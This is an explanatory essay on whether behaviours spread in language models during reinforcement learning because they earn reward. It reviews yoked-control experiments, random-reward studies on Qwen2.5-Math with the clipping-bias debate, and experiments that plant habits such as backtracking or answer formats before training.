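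*Alerts for Assessing "Biological Constraints" on Learning* (Overmier and Meyers-Manor, 2015) points out that no two animals are equally sensitive, so such mismatches are inevitable. In *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, Cormier (1974) ran three experiments on 228 rabbits, using remedies such as matching the partners beforehand and yoking animals to themselves. Cormier concluded that the difference between avoiding and yoked rabbits came entirely from the bias such mismatches create, not from control.

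Maier and Seligman replied in a footnote that Church's objection concerns yoked animals used as a control group, whereas in helplessness experiments the yoked animals are the ones under study. This defence doesn't work for a test of selection, because there the yoked subject is the control.

One remedy is to use each animal as its own yoked control. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026) let mice press a lever for food and shocked them on every eighth press. They then gave each mouse a second lever and replayed the shocks from its own previous trial, whatever it pressed. The mice held back from pressing because of the link between pressing and shock, not merely because they were getting shocks. But each mouse has already had one round of shocks when the replay begins.

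Two copies of a model can start with identical weights, which removes the mismatch between individuals. The copies diverge once they sample different answers, and from then on the rewards track only one copy's progress. Schulz argues that random draws favour neither copy systematically. This is true of the draws, but it doesn't fully answer Church, whose argument also covered variation within one animal over time. Schulz's Experiment 2 answers that argument by fixing all answers and rewards before training.

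### Experiment 1: how often the copies gave the rewarded answer

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million weights, and trained only 37.7 million of them. In a text game, the model answers A or B twice, which gives four possible sequences, written with 0 for A and 1 for B. Schulz first taught the model to answer 10 in this game and 01 in a second game, using 128 updates towards the right answers.

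Eight pairs of copies then trained for 64 updates, with eight plays of the game per update. One copy in each pair, the contingent copy, received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after answering 10 and with probability 0.1 after anything else. The other, the yoked copy, received the same reward on each play as the contingent copy, whatever it answered. Both copies received a penalty of 0.2 whenever they answered B at the first turn, representing the effort of pressing the panel. The algorithm compared each play's reward minus penalty with the average of the other seven plays and made the better sequences more probable. Every copy also rehearsed the second game in the same way during each update.

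The average payoffs in this table follow from those rules. The contingent copies received a reward in about 89% of plays, so their twins did too.

| Sequence | Payoff, contingent | Payoff, yoked | Plays, contingent | Plays, yoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 4,039 | 634 |
| 00 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 23 | 2,369 |
| 01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 34 (with 11) | 1,093 (with 11) |
| 11 | −0.10 | 0.69 | see 01 | see 01 |

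The contingent copies answered 10 in 98.6% of their 4,096 plays and the yoked copies in 15.5%. The amount and timing of reward can't explain the gap, because each pair of twins received the same rewards in the same order. Answering 10 also earned almost the same reward in both arms, but it remained common only where it brought more reward than the alternatives. This is direct evidence that a trait's frequency depends on its advantage over the alternatives, not on how much reward the copies that have it receive.

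However, the yoked copies were still under selection. For a contingent copy, answering B first reduced its reward by 0.2 but was necessary for the likely reward. Yoking removed only the benefit, so a yoked copy did 0.2 worse on average with 10 than with 00, and the yoked copies moved to 00. Schulz therefore compared a large positive advantage with a negative one, not with zero. The 83-point gap combines the effect of no longer rewarding 10 with the effect of penalizing it.

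The counts allow a rough separation, because neither answer carried a penalty at the second turn. Plays that ended in A (10 or 00) made up 99% of the contingent copies' plays and 73% of the yoked copies'. So a habit that had lost its advantage but gained no penalty mostly survived, at least on average over the 64 updates. The comparison still isn't clean, because the second answer follows a different first answer in the two arms, and rehearsing 01 may have encouraged copies to end in B. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would measure the effect properly.

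Yoking also changes how often the other answers are rewarded. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* raises this problem about experiments in which pigeons earn food by varying their behaviour. A yoked pigeon gets food whether it varies or not, so none of its responses goes consistently unrewarded, and going unrewarded can itself make behaviour more variable. In Schulz's game, the other three sequences earned a reward 10% of the time for a contingent copy and 89% of the time for its yoked twin. This difference matters less for the model because the algorithm uses only differences from the average reward, so raising the reward for the sequence 10 has much the same effect as lowering the reward for the other three.

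A bigger limitation is that the model had already learned to answer 10. The contingent copies gave that answer 98.6% of the time, counting the first updates, so the frequency had almost no room to rise. The gap between the arms arose mostly because the yoked copies lost the habit. The experiment therefore shows that linked rewards can preserve a common habit that would otherwise decline, but not that they can make a rare habit common.

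Some evidence of growth comes from the later test, in which Schulz trained every copy separately towards each of the four sequences, with new answer letters. Both arms came close to the best possible score within 16 updates. Since the same weights could learn any of the four sequences, depending on which was rewarded, the reward rule must have determined which one they learned. But the algorithm computed the expected reward exactly from the model's probabilities, so a sequence didn't have to appear by chance before reward could strengthen it.

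### Experiment 2: fixing the answers too

In Experiment 1, the two copies in each pair received the same rewards but practised different answers. In Experiment 2, Schulz removed this difference by writing every answer in advance, so both copies trained on the same sequences in the same order. This experiment used 16 new pairs from the same starting model, and the game no longer had a cost. Two of the eight plays in each update contained 10. Schulz rewarded the contingent copy for those two plays and the noncontingent copy for two plays chosen without regard to their answers.

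If training kept only the rewarded plays, the share of 10 would go from 25% to 100% in the contingent arm and stay at 25% on average in the other. The covariance term of the Price equation is therefore 0.75 in the contingent arm and zero on average in the other, even though both arms have the same answers and the same number of rewards. This manipulates the link more cleanly than Experiment 1 does. But Schulz wrote the copies' answers during training, so those answers can't show which habit spread. The main outcome is how fast the copies later learned something else.

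### Faster learning afterwards

Schulz uses "plasticity" to mean how fast a model learns from further training. In both experiments, each copy kept only its weights and then trained on a new task. Its gain was its average performance after training began minus its performance just before, so starting out better at the task didn't count as learning.

In Experiment 1, the contingent copies gained 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins, averaged over the four target sequences (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in all eight pairs. In Experiment 2, the new task had three answer options and three turns, so no copy could reuse the practised sequence. The contingent copies gained 8.67 points more over the first eight updates (7.71 to 9.45), and again gained more in all 16 pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures expected payoff and the other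 the probability of a fully correct answer.

All eight pairs in Experiment 1 came from the same starting model, so they were not fully independent. Schulz therefore trained eight more starting models independently and ran three pairs from each. The difference averaged 3.02 points and was positive for all eight models. With four starting models of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 3.90 points. The exception was the target 01, the reverse of the rewarded sequence. Its difference across the eight new models was only 0.61 points, and the interval included zero. Every copy had kept practising 01 in the second game, which may have left less to learn.

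The twins could differ because control helped one copy or because its absence harmed the other. To find out which, Schulz trained reference copies, which made only the rehearsal updates and did no reward learning. Compared with the reference copies, yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (−0.22 to 1.50) and contingent copies gained 3.81 points more (3.29 to 4.34). So the difference was mostly a benefit of linked rewards, unlike in the dog experiment, where the yoked animals did far worse than untreated ones. Schulz leaves open whether control can also make animals do better than untreated ones, but *Metaplasticity and behavior* reports that rats that had controlled shocks to a leg later learned faster than rats without earlier shocks. Lack of control also did harm there, since the yoked rats failed to learn.

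Another arm tested how much of the benefit came from practice. Each matched clone trained on the answers that a contingent copy had given, in the same order, but by imitation and without the individual rewards. The clones gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, nearly as much as the contingent copies' 3.81. Rewards in Experiment 1 may therefore have sped up later learning mainly by changing which answers the copies practised. Differences in practice can't explain the benefit in Experiment 2, but its linked rewards always favoured the same sequence, while the unlinked ones favoured a random one. Schulz therefore leaves open whether the benefit needs linked rewards or only training that pushes consistently in one direction. The clones' result supports the second explanation, since imitation gave their training a consistent direction without any rewards.

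The gain in speed was a side effect of training on something else, so it isn't evidence that selection favoured fast learning. Neither arm rewarded a copy for learning quickly, and Schulz didn't keep the faster copies and discard the others. The gain also wasn't visible in the copies' answers before the new training. On two of the four targets in Experiment 1, the contingent copies started behind their twins and then overtook them. Schulz predicted the differences before the new training began, using a linear approximation of how each copy's answers would respond to a change in its weights. When Schulz gave both twins the same response to weight changes but kept their own starting answers, the predicted difference almost vanished.

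### Yoking in a real training run

Schulz's experiments used small models and an artificial game, but the design could extend to ordinary post-training. Schulz suggests randomly reassigning rewards for a growing share of the prompts, and predicts that later learning would slow as the share grows. In the same runs, researchers could also count how often a habit such as checking appears. Changing the share would vary the strength of selection, which is one of the five checks from biology.

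The result would be harder to interpret than in the game, where the reward rule specified the exact sequence that Schulz counted. In mathematics training, reassigning rewards at random removes the advantage of correct answers and of everything that goes with correctness, including checking and answer length. If checking then became rarer, researchers would still need the knockout test to tell whether it had earned reward itself or had been hitchhiking. Experiments on mathematics training have also found that a habit can keep spreading when rewards are random.

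## A habit that spreads under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion weights, using random rewards. Each answer received a reward of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, whatever it contained, so no kind of answer earned more on average than any other. After 300 training steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

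The model's habit of writing Python code in the middle of a solution also spread. It often writes code and then an output for it, although it cannot run code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and track it by searching answers for the word "python". Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers used code. They also tried three other rewards: for matching the model's most common answer before training, for matching such an answer when it was wrong, and for putting anything in the box meant for the final answer.

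| Reward | Accuracy gain after 300 steps (points) | Answers with code after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 47% |
| Most common answer | 27.1 | 72% |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 86% |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 82% |
| Anything in the box | 13.8 | 93% |

Code use rose gradually with coin-toss rewards and later reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, it rose sharply at first and then fell below its starting level.

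The first part of the run with correct rewards looks like ordinary selection. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, against 28.0% of those without, so keeping only the correct answers would have raised the share with code from 65% to 80%. But code also spread when it earned no more reward than anything else, so the early rise alone doesn't show that code spread because it earned reward.

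### Why random rewards give no trait an advantage

Shao and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each problem, it samples a group of answers, here 16. It estimates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the answer, this estimate averages zero whether or not the answer contains code.

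Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are correct too, so the pushes towards and away from correct answers cancel on average. The large share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Because the rewards are random, the covariance between code and reward in the Price equation is zero on average when reward is the measure of success. A consistent rise in code use must therefore have a cause other than selection by reward. A rise in a single run could be due to chance, which biologists call drift. In the simplest biological models, a variant with no advantage eventually takes over with a probability equal to its starting frequency, so a habit found in 65% of answers would take over in about two runs out of three. Seeing a common habit become nearly universal in one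 or two runs is therefore only weak evidence that something other than drift caused it.

Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and in every case accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. Accuracy also rose consistently in repeated runs with different random seeds. Nothing changed when the reward probability was zero, as expected when every answer gets the same reward.

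### How clipping could favour common habits

Shao and colleagues' proposed cause is a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm doesn't sample new answers after every update. In their setup, the model wrote 1,024 answers and then made eight updates from them, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated version of the model. To stop the model moving too far on old answers, GRPO tracks the probability of each token, or piece of text. It divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If r is this ratio and A is the answer's advantage estimate, GRPO tries to increase

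min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here "clip" replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and a ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The limits do two things:

1. When an answer earned an above-average reward, its tokens get pushed up until their probability has risen by 20%. Beyond that point the upward push stops.
2. When an answer earned a below-average reward, its tokens get pushed down until their probability has fallen by 20%. Beyond that point the downward push stops.

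With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average while its probability stays within the limits. Above the upper limit, answers that happen to be rewarded no longer push the token up, but unrewarded ones still push it down, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, the average push is upward. So the expected update is not zero, even though the rewards contain no information.

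These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. The upper limit never holds back a token with probability 0.9, because the limit would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, a gain of 0.002. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write.

The example doesn't quite establish this, because the lower limit helps rare tokens. If the probability of the token at 0.01 falls below 0.008, updates push it back up on average. But a probability has to rise by a factor of 1.2 to reach the upper limit and fall by a factor of 1.25 to reach the lower one. If random updates multiply and divide probabilities by similar factors, rare tokens will reach the upper limit slightly more often and lose a little probability overall.

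On this account, code spread because it was already common, and accuracy rose because this model is more accurate when it uses code. The same bias should not improve a model whose common habits are bad. OLMo2-7B-SFT, from another model family, used code in 98% of its answers. It was correct in 21% of those answers, compared with 40% of its few answers without code. Random rewards didn't improve its accuracy.

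### What happened without clipping

To test whether clipping caused the rise, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways: deleting the limits from the algorithm, enlarging the batch for each update, or sampling fewer answers at a time. The last two allow only one update per set of answers, so no probability has moved yet and the limits never apply. In their main comparison, code use and accuracy rose with clipping, but no run without it showed the same rise in 650 steps.

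In repeated runs with the limits deleted, accuracy varied widely between seeds. Some runs reached high scores, but there was no meaningful gain on average. Drift without a bias would produce roughly this pattern. The runs with adjusted batches were more stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so their lack of improvement is weaker evidence about clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test with the same model and closely matched settings, and found nearly the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it could get worse. They found that the limits applied to about 0.1% of tokens, and calculated that the correction due to clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped term it corrects. They argue that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal.

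The comparison of sizes can't show that clipping is too weak, because under random rewards the larger term averages zero. Independent random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or 289, updates, and 300 steps of eight updates each make 2,400. This doesn't show that clipping is strong enough, since the steady part of its correction could be much smaller than one-seventeenth of the larger term.

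The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but Shao and colleagues had also seen some of these, and the two groups disagree about the average result. Chen, Li and colleagues mainly tracked accuracy and entropy (how varied the model's outputs are). Clipping lowered entropy, as expected if it concentrates probability on common habits. To settle whether clipping makes code use more common, someone would need to count code use in many runs with and without clipping.

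The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. Shao and colleagues revised it in February 2026, two months after the rebuttal appeared, and presented clipping bias as the explanation in the new abstract.

### Whether code raised the accuracy

Even if clipping made code use spread, something else may have raised the scores. Shao and colleagues tested this by changing code use directly. When they made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. When they rewarded only the word "python", more than 99% of answers used code within 20 steps, and accuracy rose at least as much.

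They also tried the reverse, rewarding an answer only if it met the original criterion and contained no Python. Accuracy then stopped improving under the reward for a filled box, which fits the idea that code had produced that gain. But the rewards for wrong answers still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before, so they must have spread some useful habit other than writing code. One candidate is avoiding repetition, since this model tends to repeat itself and rewarding it for not doing so also improved its performance.

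A further problem with the prompt experiment is that Latin placeholder text also worked. When Shao and colleagues put it in front of the problems, accuracy rose to 68.8% without any training, which is higher than with the Python sentence and close to the 70.8% reached with random rewards. The model's 49.4% under its default prompt was evidently far below what it could already do, so almost any change might have helped. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for errors in how models had been evaluated by comparing the scores reported in a list of papers with official or standardised ones, and *Spurious Rewards* was first on that list.

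### Memorised problems and stronger models

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in its original training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes a study that gave models 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B, from another model family, completed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark in the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

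Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the changes from all rewards except the correct one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

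Memorisation could explain why the model had room to become more accurate, but not why random rewards would push it towards recalling answers rather than away. This account therefore still needs a bias in the training or a good deal of luck. It also doesn't explain the rise in code use.

Chen, Li and colleagues think memorisation can't fully explain the gains, because they found gains in models outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run became unstable and collapsed. It also improved with clipping. However, they say the models it came from show signs of having seen MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the problems, did not gain in the same way.

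Their explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate how much of the push towards correct answers disappears, on average, when coin tosses replace correct rewards:

average loss = n(G − n)/G

When n of G answers are correct, the loss is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, that is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either two or 14 are. But the same formula gives the entire push that correct rewards would have provided, and coin tosses remove all of that push on average, for strong and weak models alike. The formula can help explain why a model that is usually right fluctuates less than one that is right half the time, but it doesn't explain why either would improve.

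In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid testing on memorised ones. They used OLMo-2, an open model with checkpoints published from throughout its original training. They took one checkpoint from the end of the main stage and one from early in the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data. They then trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

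This closely resembles yoking, except that the two learners start with different weights. Both had the same answers and rewards, so training selected the same things in each. The difference between them must come from what each model learned from those answers and rewards, which counts as transmission in the Price equation.

Luck also mattered a great deal. The best of 16 runs took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues saw similar variation when they replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%, and without the instruction no run went above 23%. The prompt evidently affects which habits training can strengthen, even when it contains no problem to solve.

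In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi listed clipping, memorisation and model strength as competing explanations and called the question open. They noted that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. These differences make the opposite results hard to reconcile, particularly for a model whose score rises by 19 points with added placeholder text.

### Random rewards as a control

Whatever the mechanism, a habit that spreads under real rewards may have done so without any advantage. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with uninformative rewards as diagnostic controls. Gupta and Joshi also recommend comparing results with those from random and format rewards, and testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

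After 150 training steps, code reasoning appeared in 47% of answers under correct rewards and 82% under random rewards, the control. Correct rewards therefore made code 35 points less common than random rewards did, probably because code lost its accuracy advantage during training. Before training, answers with code were more than twice as likely to be correct as those without it. By step 150 of the run with correct rewards, Shao and colleagues' counts imply that about 74% of answers with code were correct, compared with about 82% of those without it.

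This comparison is observational, since the model may by then have been using code mainly on harder problems. Each count also comes from a single trained model. But the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that initially used code in 92% of its answers. Its answers were correct 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Correct rewards lowered its code use too.

Comparing a run with the random arm can mislead. If clipping spreads code in the random arm, it may also do so under correct rewards, and subtracting one arm from the other removes the effect only if it is equally strong in both. When coin tosses set the rewards, the sixteen answers to a problem almost never all get the same reward, so nearly every problem produces an update. With correct rewards, a problem that the model always solves or always fails produces no update. The random arm could therefore have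 more clipping and more drift than the run it is meant to match.

Researchers could reduce this mismatch by shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each problem, so that each problem keeps the same number of rewarded answers. As with yoked copies, they would still need the knockout test to tell whether code itself earned reward.

Researchers could find out how biased the control is by running it over many seeds, with clipping on and off, and for habits that start out at different frequencies. If clipping explains the spread, common habits should spread and rare ones should decline. Existing habits also differ in many other ways, but experimenters can set a habit's starting frequency by planting it before training.

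## Planting habits in a model and changing which one pays

Researchers can plant a habit in a model by fine-tuning it on examples or by adding examples to its pretraining text. They then know how common the habit was before reinforcement learning began, and they can compare models that started with it and without it. But if every model is trained with the same reward rule, this comparison only shows whether the habit had to be there at the start. To find out whether a habit spread because it earned more reward, researchers have to change which habit the rule rewards.

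### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, planted habits in models to explain why one model learned much more than another from the same training. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are similar in size, both played badly at first. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. The training rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for correct format, so it did not directly reward any particular habit.

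Gandhi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, count four habits in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did, and more often than a Llama model over twenty times as large. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this could have been a coincidence.

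The researchers therefore fine-tuned copies of the models on 1,000 worked games before the reinforcement learning. Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote the solutions, with instructions on which habits to use. In five arms, the examples contained backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other three habits, or all four habits. In a sixth arm, the examples showed all four habits, but every solution was wrong. Two control arms had no reasoning. One left the space for it empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples with all four habits.

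With planted habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. The two control arms ended at about 30 to 35%, roughly where Llama ended without preparation, so room to write longer answers wasn't enough to improve it. The arm with wrong solutions did as well as the arm with correct ones, so Llama can't have improved merely by copying good answers.

The placeholder controls don't show whether Llama needed these particular habits or just some sensible reasoning to start from, but another experiment helps answer this. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected to contain either many or few examples of the four habits and rewritten in the same format. After reinforcement learning, only the model trained on the habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen. Neither experiment shows which habit mattered most. Every arm with correct solutions included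 backtracking, so verification was never tested alone.

### How rare a useful habit can be

In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the planted habits were already common when reinforcement learning began. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) varied how common the habit was. They trained small models from scratch to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A share p of the training examples showed the running product step by step (long answers), and the rest showed only the final answer (short answers). The models soon got the long answers right, but their short answers were guesses, right half the time. They wrote long answers at a rate of about p.

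Suppose the share of long answers, p, is 25% and training keeps only correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, all 250 long ones are right and 375 of the 750 short ones are right, so long answers make up 250 of the 625 kept, or 40%. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so a habit that starts at 1% becomes the majority after seven rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified model. They showed that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, provided long answers aren't exponentially rare in the number of inputs.

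In the experiments with p at 25%, reinforcement learning quickly took the models from guessing to 100% accuracy, and their answers grew from one step to 50. Models that continued the original training, without rewards, still gave short guesses after about ten million examples. More of the original training therefore doesn't explain why long answers spread.

The researchers tested the models both by sampling at random and by always taking the most probable next token. The second method made the change look more sudden than it was. With it, a model writes no long answers if it writes them less than a third of the time when sampled at random, and only long answers if it writes them more often than that. In the calculation above, a single round raises the share from 25% to 40%, so the habit would appear to go from never to always when its actual share had risen by only 15 points.

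### Why a habit's fate depends on its rivals

When Gandhi and colleagues planted all four habits in a model, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and backward chaining and subgoal setting rarer. But each of the two declining habits persisted when the researchers planted it with backtracking alone, even though the game and the reward rule were the same.

Game theorists describe such situations with the replicator equation. As *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) explains it, a strategy becomes more common if its payoff is above the population's average, and rarer if its payoff is below. If a strategy has share x and reward r, and the average reward is R, then

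dx/dt = x(r − R)

Suppose a habit appears in half of a model's answers, and those answers get a reward of 0.4. If the other half get 0.2, the average is 0.3 and the habit spreads. If the other half get 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the habit declines, even though its own reward hasn't changed.

This explanation fits Gandhi and colleagues' result only loosely, because a single answer can contain all four habits. Some habits may instead have left less room for others, since answers were limited to 1,024 tokens and a list of subgoals leaves fewer tokens for trying solutions. Backward chaining may have persisted alongside backtracking without having any advantage. If nearly every answer in that arm contained it, there were few answers without it for training to favour. A knockout test on backward chaining in each arm could help show whether it had an advantage.

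Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one solution after another. Counting habits by their wording would therefore find fewer checks, even if the model was still comparing each attempt with the target.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied habits that exclude each other more clearly. They sorted answers into types, which they call reasoning patterns, using a language model for an easier version of Countdown and for hard mathematics problems, and fixed rules for long sums. They then measured each pattern's success rate by giving a model the start of an answer that followed the pattern and letting it finish. After reinforcement learning, models used the more successful patterns more often, but the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly changed.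 Accuracy can therefore rise because a model uses better methods more often, even if it gets no better at carrying them out.

Supplying the opening intervenes on the pattern but doesn't remove every confounder. The openings came from the original model's own answers, so if that model used a pattern mostly on easy problems, the pattern could still look more successful than it was. Chen, Li and Zou also say that the patterns found by a language model need further validation. They didn't change which pattern was rewarded, so they could observe that successful patterns spread but couldn't test whether they spread because they were successful.

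They also calculated which mix of patterns would be best for the training objective. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If the success rate of each pattern stays fixed, then at the optimum

new share ∝ old share × exp(success rate/β)

If training reaches the optimum with β at 0.001, a pattern that succeeds one percentage point more often than another grows in frequency by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the other. Even a slight advantage can therefore let one pattern take over almost completely.

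A better pattern can take a long time to spread if it starts out rare, because gradient training slows rare patterns in a way that the replicator equation doesn't. In Chen, Li and Zou's simplified model, each pattern's share depends on a score, which changes at the rate x(r − R), where x is the pattern's share, r is its success rate and R is the average success rate. When x is small, the score changes slowly, even if the pattern is much better than average. In one of their examples, the best pattern starts at 5% of answers and the second best at 70%. Suppose these succeed 90% and 60% of the time, and a third pattern, with the remaining 25%, succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is then 49%.

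| Pattern | Starting share | Success rate | Share after reweighting by reward | Rate of change of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 90% | 9% | 0.021 |
| Second best | 70% | 60% | 86% | 0.077 |
| Worst | 25% | 10% | 5% | −0.098 |

Reweighting the answers by reward would immediately raise the best pattern to 9%. Under gradient training, the best pattern's score also rises, but the second-best pattern's score rises almost four times as fast, so the best pattern at first becomes rarer. It eventually takes over, after the second-best pattern has replaced the worst and raised the average. So a habit that declines early in training may still be the best one available.

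### Which answer format took over

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested whether the most successful habit comes to dominate in practice. They trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, so they knew where every habit came from. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language. They then rewarded correct answers to grade-school word problems and tracked how often each format appeared.

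One format nearly always drove out the others, often within the first pass through the problems.

| Weights | Worked problems in the training text | Most accurate format at the start | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | Python function | Python function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | Python function | Python function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times over | Python function | Tagged code |
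| 1 billion | All three sets | Python function | Ordinary language |

In most runs, the format that was most accurate at the start took over, as selection by reward would predict. The most common format at the start did not always win. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training data, the model began with tagged code in 62% of its answers and the Python function in 28%, but the Python function still took over.

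The last two rows of the table are exceptions. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and the Python function was still more accurate, but tagged code took over and overall accuracy fell. When they used GRPO instead of their usual algorithm, a different format again took over in each of the two mixtures, so luck during reinforcement learning is a less likely explanation. Luck in the original training is still possible, because they don't report a second model of the same size for either mixture.

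In the larger model, ordinary language became the dominant format even though it was the rarest at the start and less accurate than the Python function. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at answering correctly in ordinary language. If so, accuracy at the start is a poor measure of a format's advantage over the whole run, because a model can improve faster in one format than in another. The larger model did end with higher accuracy than the smaller one trained on the same text. This could explain how ordinary language stayed dominant, but not how it spread while it was still rare and less accurate. The clipping bias that may spread habits under random rewards doesn't explain the early spread either, because it should favour common habits.

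These experiments changed the training text but not the reward rule. Extra examples of a format can make the model both use it more often and get better at it, so the format's starting frequency and its reward advantage can change together. To separate them, someone would have to start several runs from the same model and lower the reward for the winning format until it scored no higher than its rivals.

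The algorithm also affected the result. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the 150-million-weight model kept some answers in ordinary language. In one GRPO run, an earlier checkpoint would have suggested that ordinary language was about to win, but the Python function then overtook it. Zhao and colleagues also tried Expert Iteration, in which they fine-tuned the original model on correct answers, used the fine-tuned model to write new answers, and started the next round from the original model again. This produced only a mild shift between formats, which they suspect is because each round started from the same weights.

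### Reversing which habit pays

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, planted two habits in a model and then chose which one to reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions answered by two invented characters. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels. Alice starts each answer with "I am Alice", answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions. Bob gives his own name, refuses A questions and answers B questions correctly. Afterward, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

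Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Across five random seeds, it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. When they trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob.

This experiment is the reversal among the five checks from biology, and it directly tests whether reward makes a habit spread. The two arms used the same planted habits, questions and algorithm, and differed only in the label, which determined which habit was rewarded. If the algorithm had favoured Alice for some other reason, such as a slight difference in wording, she would have gained in both arms. Drift would have produced different winners in different runs.

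The experiment also shows how to tell selection for a trait from selection of it. The reward depended only on the answer, but in this model the name "I am Alice" affected reward through the words that followed it. When Barzdukas and colleagues began the model's answer with "I am Alice", it answered A questions correctly, and when they began it with "I am Bob", it refused them. The habit of refusing B questions, however, was a hitchhiker. Training on A questions included no B questions, so refusing them could not increase reward, but the refusals spread because fine-tuning had tied them to the name Alice.

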